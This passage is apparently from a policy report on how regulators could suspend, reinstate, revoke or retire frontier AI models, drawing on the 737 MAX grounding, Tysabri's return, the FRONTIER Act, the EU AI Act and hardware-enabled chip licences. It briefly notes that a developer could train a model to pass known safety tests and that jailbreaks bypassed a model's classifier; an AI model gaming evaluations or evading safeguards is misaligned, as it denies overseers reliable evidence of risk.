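A developer could apply for rescission at any time. The Secretary would have 14 days to grant or deny the application, after consulting the Under Secretary, and would have to give written reasons. The developer could therefore get an answer sooner than through the hearing on a provisional order, which may take 30 days. If Anthropic had received such an order on 12 June and applied the same day, a decision would have been due by 26 June.

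After a refusal, the Secretary could summarily deny another application about the same order unless it rests substantially on facts that are new or that the developer could not reasonably have obtained before. This would stop a developer from repeatedly filing the same application. It shouldn't hurt a developer that has kept working, because new test results count as new facts.

The 14-day deadline is weak because nothing happens if the Secretary misses it. The application is neither granted nor denied, and the order stays in force. Under a final order, the developer could probably ask a federal court to compel a decision, since courts can generally make agencies do what a statute requires. Under a provisional order, the bill bars almost all court review, so the developer would have to wait for the order to lapse.

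The Secretary would have to publish rescissions but not refusals, so other developers could study the evidence that had succeeded but not the evidence that had failed.

A suspension order normally covers altered versions of the model, so a developer that retrained the model to fix it could not release the result as a new model and would need a rescission that covered it. An order can also extend to development and internal use, which could prevent the developer from retraining or testing the model in the first place. The Secretary can limit an order to particular purposes, and a carefully drafted order would exempt repair and testing under controlled conditions.

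### Who has to prove that the danger has passed

The bill puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing on a provisional order, but section 8(g) doesn't assign it to anyone. The omission matters whenever the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. For example, two laboratories might find nothing wrong with a repaired model while a third finds a partial bypass that might or might not make a serious attack possible. The model would return if the Secretary had to prove that the danger remains, but would stay suspended if the developer had to prove that it has gone.

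American agencies usually put the burden of proof on whoever asks for a decision, so the Secretary would probably leave it with the developer. But the burden shifts to the Secretary when a final order comes up for renewal after 90 days, because renewal requires a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with mixed results could be refused reinstatement on day 80 and get the model back on day 90, because officials might lack the evidence for a new finding.

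Requiring the developer to make its case first is reasonable, because it knows the model best and holds the logs, and because mistakenly reinstating a model could kill many people. But no number of tests can prove that a model is harmless. A fairer rule might require the developer to prove only that it had met the criteria in the order. The Secretary would then have to show why the danger remained. Officials would also have more reason to write precise criteria, since those criteria would bind them.

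Some of the evidence could come from the bill's independent verification organisations (IVOs). Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer has made the fixes an IVO recommended, or to monitor changes in risk after a serious incident. If the Secretary had demanded a fix that no IVO had recommended, checking it would probably fall under the last purpose.

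The bill doesn't say how fast an IVO must complete these assessments, so they may not be finished within the 14-day deadline. In the ordinary procedure, a developer has 14 days after an assessment report to describe its fixes, and the IVO has another seven days to judge them. The IVO's opinion may cover steps the developer only "intends to take". A developer would be wise to get the IVO's opinion on the finished repair before applying for rescission.

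The IVO that assessed the model may also have missed the original fault and may be reluctant to admit it. Section 5(h) refers to "a licensed IVO", which seems to let the Under Secretary choose a different one. Smaller developers would have no IVO, so the government would have to test their repairs itself or rely on the developers' own test results.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. A report by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020) describes how flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents. MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor data was wrong, and MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

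Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The procedure depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting correctly. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. It later decided that safe flight must not depend on how quickly pilots recognised the fault and reacted correctly.

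The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing and others had to correct.

| Problem | Main change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares two, and stops using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It can activate only once for each event |
| Repeated commands could leave pilots without enough control | A limit on MCAS preserves enough control for the pilots |
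| Crews could not manage the fault and the alarms it set off | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A very rare computer fault required a quick reaction from the pilots | The flight computers check each other and can shut down a wrong command |
| A repair had left a replacement sensor miscalibrated | A further check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft |

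Boeing and the FAA found the rare computer fault during the review, although it had not caused either crash. They also found that some wiring did not meet a 2007 safety rule, and Boeing had to reroute it in 12 areas of the aircraft. A review limited to the known cause of the crashes would have missed both problems.

More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. The FAA says the review lasted more than 22 months. The grounding lasted about 20 months, so the review began before it.

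Boeing ran most of the tests, as FAA rules provide. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator testing and carried out about 50 hours of its own. It made all the decisions on whether the changes complied with the rules, though in other projects it can delegate such decisions to Boeing's staff. It also set up an advisory board of experts, some from NASA and the Air Force, who had played no part in the original certification. The board gave Boeing and the FAA 11 tasks and closed them only when it was satisfied with the results.

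The FAA rejected one proposed improvement because it concluded that the change would make the aircraft less safe. A faulty sensor could set off a loud false alarm, and foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. Six FAA pilots of different heights tried this in 42 simulator tests. They could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling a nearby breaker by mistake could also stop the noise but cause other faults that the crew might not notice.

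Changes to the software also made some test results out of date. Early in the review, an FAA board found that pilots would need classroom training on the new software but no simulator session. The finding applied only if the design stayed the same. Boeing then had to modify the software several times, so the board tested it again, this time with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union. The final rules required simulator training too, which Boeing had proposed partly because the aircraft had been out of service for more than a year.

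The FAA also had to decide whether the altered aircraft was still a 737 MAX. It concluded that the changes were not "substantial", the term for changes extensive enough to require a complete new investigation. Boeing therefore had to show that the changes met the aircraft's existing requirements. The FAA still reviewed the whole system that controls the horizontal tail surface, and that review revealed the wiring problem.

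The FAA rescinded the grounding order on 18 November 2020, but most aircraft could not fly that day. For the existing American fleet, the rescission took effect only after the FAA published a directive in the Federal Register (FAA, 2020). That directive required corrective action before further flight, and airlines also had to complete maintenance and pilot training (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020). FAA inspectors would also review in person each aircraft built during the grounding and approve every American airline's training programme (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). Other countries made their own decisions about returning the aircraft to service.

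The head of the FAA said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, Flying magazine reported. But victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and alleged the agency was too close to Boeing. The agency had approved the original design and was now judging the repair mostly on the manufacturer's data. The advisory board reduced this problem, though some of its members were FAA employees. An AI authority that had licensed a faulty model would face the same suspicion.

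The aircraft review is a poor guide to AI in other ways. Engineers could trace how the failure of a single part would affect the rest of the design, but nobody can do this reliably with the billions of numbers in a frontier model. Airlines fly an approved version of the software until the FAA approves a change, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change its instructions, filters and tools every week. A 20-month review could also easily outlast a model's commercial life. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and was preparing its successor, Astra, by August.

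### Tysabri

Boeing could remove the fault from its aircraft, but regulators could only reduce the danger of Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, so their choice was harder. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tysabri in November 2004. The manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, withdrew it in February 2005 after patients in trials developed PML, a rare brain disease. MDedge's *Tysabri Is Again Available* reports three cases, and FDAnews reports that two of the patients died. The FDA stopped the trials, but the companies had paused sales voluntarily.

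Investigators first re-examined the trial participants for other cases and found none, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab* (natalizumab is the drug's generic name). The FDA's *Natalizumab* page shows that the agency let trials resume only after this result, a year after it had stopped them.

Evidence of natalizumab's benefit came from two trials that followed more than 2,000 patients for two years. In *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, Apatoff described the drug as highly effective at reducing signs of the disease, and disclosed that he belonged to Biogen's speakers' bureau. But before an advisory committee met in March 2006, FDA staff warned that the risk was "not well quantified" and that they didn't know which patients should accept it. Psychiatric Times reported that after two days of hearings, all 12 committee members voted for the drug's return,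 although five opposed offering it as a first treatment.

The committee also recommended requiring every patient to register and attend regular check-ups. Biogen then submitted a plan, called TOUCH, for distributing the drug. The FDA allowed the drug to return in June 2006, about 15 months after it had left the market. It did so by approving a supplemental licence application, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA allows reintroduction of Tysabri, after review of Biogen's TOUCH scheme* (2006).

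The new terms for Tysabri required prescribing doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies to register, and doctors were told to end treatment at the first sign of PML, according to The Hospitalist. Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, adds that the label carried a prominent boxed warning. Patients were to take Tysabri without other multiple sclerosis drugs, and doctors were generally to reserve it for people who had not been helped by other treatments or could not tolerate them.

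The FDA openly accepted that more patients would die from the drug. Steven Galson, who ran its drug centre, called the decision "one of the very rare cases" in which a withdrawn drug could return. He and his colleagues had judged the benefit worth the risk for some patients.

This may be the better comparison for a model like Fable 5, whose ability to find software flaws makes it useful and dangerous. A developer can't remove that danger without removing much of the benefit, so the authority has to decide who may use the model and how closely to watch them. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, but reinstatement under section 8(g) depends only on risk. A Secretary who followed it strictly could not restore a model that still posed an imminent danger, even if its benefits outweighed that danger.

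But the FDA could count cases of harm, because doctors can diagnose PML and every patient in the programme was on a register. Criminals hide their misuse of a model, and their victims may never learn that a model was involved, so a month without reported harm after a model's return is weak evidence of safety. The drug also stayed the same from year to year, which let evidence accumulate. Patients accepted its risks in the hope of benefiting themselves, whereas the people a model endangers may never have used it.

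### What a reviewer of an AI model would have to establish

A reviewer should first check whether the repair works. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique that had triggered the June controls more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because the developer may close the attacker's account after the first few, or the attacker may learn from each failure. The reviewer should therefore consider how well the repair holds up over a whole campaign of attacks as well as how often it blocks a single prompt.

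Passing every test also gives only limited evidence that a safeguard is reliable. If a safeguard passes *n* independent tests in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, because a safeguard with that failure rate would pass all *n* tests about 5% of the time. After 300 clean tests, the safeguard might still fail once in every 100 attempts. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. OpenAI relied on a small set of replayed incidents when it restored its long-running model, and even those produced some misses.

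The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the tests, but attackers look for methods the tests did not cover. Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak before its launch, yet the government had a report of a narrower bypass within three days. Testing can show fairly well that a developer has fixed a known vulnerability, but it gives no comparable measure of the risk from undiscovered ones. Criteria for a model's return should therefore also cover how fast the developer can detect and block a new technique.

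The reviewer must then check that the repair has not caused new faults. The risk depends on the kind of repair. Anthropic's classifier sits outside the model, and its main side effect was to block more coding requests that were harmless. Retraining changes the weights and can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. The reviewer should therefore repeat all the original safety tests after retraining, though a smaller selection would probably be enough for an added filter.

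A repair can change a model so much that it is effectively a different one. The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification" in terms of how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, so the definition may not cover retraining. A practical check would be whether the earlier test results still predict how the model behaves. The authority could rerun a random sample of those tests and require fresh approval if the answers had shifted by more than they normally vary from run to run.

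Developers will run many of these tests, as Boeing did, because they have the staff and the equipment. An AI authority could repeat far more of them than the FAA did, since sending prompts to a model costs much less than flying an aircraft. The authority should choose which tests to repeat and keep some tests secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them. The harder problem is finding people who are skilled enough to attack a frontier model and don't work for its developer or a rival.

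Finally, the danger may have changed during the suspension. It may have fallen because software makers have fixed the flaws the model could exploit, or risen because criminals have built new tools around similar models. Rival models also complicate the assessment. Anthropic argued in June that other models could do everything the bypass had made possible. That argument might only partly work under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill excludes information available elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model. This rule prevents developers from citing one dangerous model to excuse another, but it could also keep a model suspended while the public continues to use an equivalent one.

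### Returning in stages

An authority that is still unsure after its review can restore the model gradually. It might first allow internal testing, then access for vetted organisations, then public access with limits on use, and then normal service. Commerce did something like this with Mythos 5 in June.

The main advantage of restoring a model in stages is that mistakes do less harm. If the repair fails while a hundred known organisations are using the model, the developer can contact all of them and stop the service within minutes. Stages also produce evidence from real work, which the FAA sought when it put ordinary airline crews in its simulators. Defenders such as hospital security teams, who may need the model most, also get it back sooner.

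Early stages can't reveal every fault, however. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it. Vetted organisations are also unlikely to attack the model the way criminals would. A successful early stage should reassure the authority about common faults, but much less about rare faults or those exposed by deliberate attacks.

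Critics of staged return object that temporary conditions tend to become permanent, because officials are blamed if something goes wrong after they lift a condition but rarely for the benefits lost by keeping it. Tysabri gives this objection some support, since TOUCH was still the only way for American patients to get the drug when Katz described its history in a later presentation. But the drug could still cause PML, so the reason for the programme remained.

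An authority can remove a condition it no longer needs. In a 2020 directive, the FAA told airlines to delete the emergency instructions it had imposed after the first crash, because the new software had made them obsolete. It made other conditions permanent, such as a ban on flying passengers with one of the aircraft's two flight computers out of order.

The FRONTIER Act would limit the problem by having orders expire after 90 days. If the Secretary reopened a model to some users but not others, the remaining restriction would lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also bans other ways of restricting models, including "conditioning" their use because of such a risk, so officials could not move the conditions into a separate agreement. The ban might not cover promises like those Anthropic made in June, because a developer could present them as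 its own idea.

The same rule could make a cautious return difficult. Suppose a repaired model has worked well for vetted users, and the Secretary wants three more months of evidence before opening it to the public. Uncertainty alone would not justify a renewal, so the Secretary would have to release the model to everyone or claim that an imminent catastrophe was still likely. Congress could add a short probation period for models returning from suspension, during which the Secretary could limit the number of users or require weekly incident reports without finding an imminent risk. The Secretary should state what evidence would end each condition. All the conditions should expire after perhaps 90 days, and the Secretary should be able to renew them only by meeting the full test for a new order.

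## Revocation, withdrawal and recall

A suspended model may come back into use. An authority may instead want to end the permission, because nobody can repair the fault or because the developer lied to get its licence. Revocation ends a licence, while withdrawal and recall, the terms in EU product law, apply to the product whether or not it has a licence. The EU has such powers in force over general-purpose AI models. In the United States, powers to revoke a model's permission have only been proposed.

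### What revocation ends

Revocation can end a developer's licence or just one model's authorisation. The developer has to apply again to regain either one.

A law should also specify whether and when the developer may reapply. For example, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's certificate, the pilot must normally wait a year before applying again. A similar wait could suit an AI company that had hidden test results, because it would deter others and give the company time to replace the people responsible. A wait makes less sense for a single model, because the authority mainly needs to know whether the repaired version is safe, and waiting a year wouldn't help it find out.

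A permanent ban on a model would also have to cover models derived from it, as suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act would.

### American proposals

Two proposals from 2024, neither of which became law, would have required developers to get approval in advance. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most dangerous systems and given it emergency powers. *Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, proposed one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, followed by monitoring.

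The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) expired without a vote. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues had introduced it in December 2024, two weeks before the congressional term ended. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A developer would have tested its model with an evaluation the office had designed, then submitted the results with a notice that it wanted to deploy. The Under Secretary in charge could have opened a review of up to 90 days, and could have forbidden deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

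The bill would have required the Under Secretary to explain a ban and allowed the developer to ask for a second review, which had to take priority over other cases and finish within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The bill set no limit on requests for a new review.

The bill created no licence to revoke, and it gave the office no express power to withdraw a model it had already cleared. A review could begin only when a developer gave notice of a deployment or challenged a ban. If the office had cleared a model in March and researchers had found in May that it could help someone build a pathogen, the office would have had no obvious way to reopen the case. A ban might have applied to a model already on sale, but only if the developer had released it before the review finished, which the bill didn't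 clearly prohibit.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a scheme for high-risk uses of AI generally, in places such as hospitals and ports. It would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures, including how reliably people can override the system and how complete its records are. A deployment that reached the threshold on every measure would get a signed digital certificate with an expiry date. The certificate could end early if there was a serious incident, the evidence proved wrong or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed the thresholds. Regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators could each end it.

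This covers the dangers that appear after release, which the Senate bill largely missed. Saparning would also publish every revocation in a tamper-evident log, so that customers and cloud companies could check the same record. But the power to revoke is far too broad. A developer could lose its certificate without doing anything wrong, and the paper sets out no hearing, appeal or way to reapply. An insurer could shut down a hospital's system to escape a costly risk. The scoring also needs correcting, because the paper defines the risk score as expected harm, but its rules allow approval only if that score is high enough.

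### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model taken off the market, even though the Act doesn't require such models to be licensed. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether the company is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards.

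Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may hold another dialogue with the company first. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic received no such assurance in June, when the Commerce Department accepted its promises but kept the option of reimposing controls if circumstances changed.

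A company that ignores one of these "requests" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act is vague about when a problem is bad enough to justify withdrawal. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 sets no separate test for withdrawal or recall, only the general requirement that all measures be "necessary and appropriate". A company would probably argue that the Commission must try milder measures first.

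How far a recall extends is also unclear. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and Article 93 uses the same words for models without defining them again. Recalling a system means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can disable a model it hosts by turning off access. If other companies have built the model into their own products and run it on their own servers, the developer may need their help to recall it.

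The company has at least ten working days to be heard before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. But Article 93 sets no expiry date for a withdrawal, no criteria for ending it and no deadline for the Commission to answer a company that has fixed the fault. The company could offer new commitments or sue in the EU's courts.

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model under Article 93. Dialogues can be private, so one may be under way.

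| Instrument | Status | Main ground | Who decides | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Defunct | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk found in a pre-release review | Under Secretary, with appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Second review or appeal |
| Saparning's certificates | Academic proposal | Incident, faulty evidence, unapproved change or new thresholds | Regulators, insurers or infrastructure operators | None stated |
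| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Breach of duties or systemic risk | European Commission | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act order | Bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Rescission or lapse |

### Notice, a second chance and a hearing

An American AI licensing law would operate alongside existing rules that protect licence holders. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, applies to federal licences generally. Before an agency begins proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements".

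The section lets the agency skip the warning and the second chance if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A developer that faked its safety tests could therefore face revocation proceedings at once. A developer whose filter failed despite honest work would normally get time to repair it, unless the failure was too dangerous to leave in place. Neither exception removes any right the developer has to a hearing under another law or the Constitution.

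The leading constitutional case on taking away a licence is *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Bell, a clergyman who drove between rural communities in Georgia, was uninsured when a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident who didn't deposit money against a possible claim, and it refused to consider whether Bell was to blame. The Supreme Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether a court might reasonably find him liable.

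Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a court might likewise require a hearing before the government ends an AI developer's licence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges would weigh three things: the importance of what the holder would lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. On the first, Bell stood to lose the licence he needed for his work, and a frontier developer might lose its main source of income.

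In an emergency, the government's interest can outweigh the others. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and let states suspend the licences of drivers who refuse a breath test. They expect courts to let the government end a model's licence in the same way if the danger is imminent.

Acting before a hearing seems right for suspension but doubtful for revocation. Once an emergency order has taken the model offline, the public is already protected, and revoking the licence the same day would add little. The risk of a mistake is also highest then, since officials may have only one report of a flaw and no time to check it. So the authority can suspend first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards, but it should normally finish the hearing before revoking. Calling an order a suspension doesn't by itself justify acting before a hearing,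 however. Georgia had only suspended Bell's licence, and it still lost because there was no emergency.

In an emergency, Congress lets the FAA revoke a pilot's certificate immediately, without holding a hearing first. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency was real. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. An AI law could copy this, although the outside review matters more than the power to skip the hearing.

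A developer might also claim that the authority had singled it out. In 2000, the Supreme Court allowed such a claim by an Illinois homeowner whose village had demanded a 33-foot easement in exchange for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it complained that rival models could find the same software flaws. Mark and Scher think this argument is highly unlikely to let a developer keep its licence, but they advise regulators to document their evidence against each developer.

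Section 558(c) protects only licence holders, and the FRONTIER Act would not license models. The bill's own rules on notice and repair would protect developers instead. Section 558(c) would probably cover the bill's independent verification organisations, which would need licences, unless Congress wrote a different rule for them.

### Repeated renewal as revocation in effect

The FRONTIER Act provides no power to revoke a model's permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew a 90-day final order any number of times by making a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk each time. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls these "emergency orders", but the bill would allow repeated renewals to keep one in force for years.

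If a provisional order ran its full 45 days before the final order replaced it, the final order would lapse on day 135. Three full renewals would keep the model offline until day 405. OpenAI began rolling out Astra only ten weeks after GPT-5.6. At that pace, a suspended model would probably be out of date before the first final order expired, and few customers would want it back after three renewals.

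Legally, the order would still be a suspension, and the developer could apply for rescission without making its whole case again. This protects a developer that can repair its model, but it helps much less if the order states that no corrective action exists, which the bill allows. The developer can then only wait for the danger to pass or for officials to run out of evidence.

Some dangers last for years, and a fixed limit could force the Secretary to release a model that was still dangerous. A better rule might allow two renewals and then require the Secretary to either end the order or seek a permanent ban. The ban would need a full hearing before someone outside the department, and the suspension would continue until the decision. If the order listed no possible repair, the hearing should come before the first renewal. One drawback is that officials might seek a ban on a model that needed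 only a few more months of work.

Congress still has time to add a limit like this. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants a different change that would let the government press companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Earlier pressure might also make long suspensions rarer.

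### Licences that expire

An authority can avoid revocation by issuing short licences and refusing to renew them. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire, because an indefinite licence would give the developer an indefinite claim to keep it. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a university did not renew a professor's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing or an explanation, because his claim to the job ended with the contract.

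This may work less well than Mark and Scher suggest. If the law required the authority to renew the licence of any developer that met the safety standards, such a developer would have a much stronger claim than the professor did. Under section 558(c), an expiring licence for a continuing activity also stays valid until the agency makes a final decision, provided the holder applied for renewal on time. The agency therefore can't end the licence by ignoring the application.

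Some researchers would build expiry into the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe AI chips that need a cryptographic licence to run at full capacity. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key, stored in memory that the chip's owner can't alter. Each licence identifies the one chip it works on and carries a number that prevents its reuse. A meter in the chip counts the work done, for example in clock cycles. When the licensed amount runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until it gets a new licence. Intel already sells some chips with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

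Letting a licence expire is more reliable than ordering a chip to stop. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues explain that the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. If the chip needs a new licence to continue, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner.

The delay depends on the licence's length. If an authority issues 90-day licences at different times and refuses all renewals from today, the average chip has 45 days left and some have nearly 90. A licence for a fixed amount of computation could last even longer, because a chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use it up. Weekly licences would shorten the delay, but the authority would have to renew hundreds of thousands of them on time, and an outage in its systems could shut down compliant data centres. In an emergency, the authority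 would still need an ordinary suspension order.

These chip licences could also conflict with section 558(c) if a government agency issued them. A developer might apply for renewal on time and keep its legal permission while the agency considered the application, but its chips would still stop on the original date. The agency would have to issue temporary keys until it decided.

Refusing to license a data centre's chips in order to stop one model would also stop everything else that runs on them, including harmless models and other customers' work. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that a chip would always allow, such as small jobs or approved models running with particular safeguards. This would limit the issuer's power, but they warn that approving a model irrevocably is risky, because its dangers may emerge long after its release.

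No government uses such a scheme to license frontier models. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described the research as nascent. The chips would have to resist tampering by their owners, who might include governments.

### Orders to delete a model

A deletion order removes the weights that revocation leaves on the developer's computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has some experience with such orders. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose app had used customers' photos to build facial recognition technology. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the photos and confirm the deletion under oath. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without proper parental consent.

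In both cases the FTC objected to how the company had obtained or used personal data. Neither company's model was a frontier model, and the FTC did not have to show that the software was dangerous in itself. The settlements are therefore a precedent for deletion as a remedy, but they give no clear basis for deleting a model because it could help with a cyberattack. Because the companies settled, no judge had to decide whether they could be forced to delete the models.

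Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more than it cost Everalbum, and nobody could reverse it if an appeal court later found the authority had made a mistake. The diseased food cases offer limited support for deleting first and holding a hearing later, because that food was rotting and dangerous to keep, whereas weights in secure storage don't deteriorate. Investigators may also need the weights, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve them. The Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without payment, and Mark and Scher note that this might require it to compensate a developer for restricting a model's release. The developer's claim would probably be stronger if the model had been deleted.

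The authority should therefore normally have the weights sealed in isolated storage until the appeals are over. Deleting them earlier makes sense if the storage isn't secure, because thieves could do more harm with a stolen model than a court could later put right.

Proving that a model is gone is difficult. An inspector can watch a company erase a file but can't be sure that no engineer or contractor has another copy. Petrie and colleagues' chips could help by logging every other chip to which they sent the weights. Whoever issues the deletion order would also have to specify whether it covers smaller models trained on the deleted model's answers.

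### Released weights

A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. An authority could ask hosting sites to remove the model and forbid cloud companies to run it, which would make it harder to find or run at scale. But if 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% of them obeyed an order to delete them, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could publish the model again.

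The decision to allow the release of open weights is effectively permanent. The 2024 Senate bill counted an open release as a deployment, so the office could have reviewed the model before anyone downloaded it. A licensing law could go further and require stronger evidence for an open release than for a hosted one. It might also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, while the authority could still have it switched off. Critics could fairly object that this would delay researchers and small companies that need the weights, and that a hosted trial would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards.

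Petrie and colleagues describe a possible middle way, in which a developer encrypts the weights so that they run only on approved chips with the safeguards in place. An authority could then recall the model from other companies' data centres by refusing to renew the chips' licences. But users could not freely inspect or change the model, which is a large part of the reason for publishing weights. The method also would not help with a model whose unencrypted weights were already public, because those would still run on ordinary chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers keep making more of those chips.

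## Retiring a model for good

Developers regularly retire models without being ordered to, usually to free computing capacity for newer ones. A licensing law would have to define "retired" more precisely than developers do, because a retired model may still be running somewhere.

### What ends when a model retires

A developer can end customers' access to a model, stop using it internally, surrender its licence or destroy the weights. If the developer ends only customers' access, its own engineers may keep running the model, for instance to compare it with its successor. If it surrenders the licence, nobody in the company may lawfully deploy the model, but the weights are still on the company's servers. Destroying the weights makes the retirement irreversible, provided nobody else has a copy.

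Developers use the word "retired" loosely, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app and that software developers can apply for API access.

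One company can also retire a model while another keeps offering it. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's two Claude services set their own dates, so their customers may keep access to a model after Anthropic's direct customers have lost it.

OpenAI's definition has a similar gap. OpenAI counts a model as shut down when it stops accepting requests "through the standard API", but says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date. Neither company's definition mentions internal use. An authority that received a retirement notice would therefore need to ask who could still run the model, on whose machines, and what the developer planned to do with the weights.

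### Notice and replacements

Developers currently choose their own notice periods. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, such as those adapted for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may retire models sooner for safety or legal compliance.

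These periods mainly protect businesses and programmers who use the API. Both companies email affected API customers, recommend a replacement and advise them to test it before the deadline. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which for most of its recent models is a year after release. Fable 5's is 9 June 2027. But this date binds only Anthropic, and the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch.

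Providers also handle the last day differently. API requests to a retired Claude model return an error, so software that still depends on the model stops working. ChatGPT instead moves old conversations to a newer model. This is more convenient, but the new model may answer differently, and the user may not notice the change.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described how each consumer account lost GPT-4o and several other models as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. OpenAI told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace them all so that users would not have to pick a model for each task.

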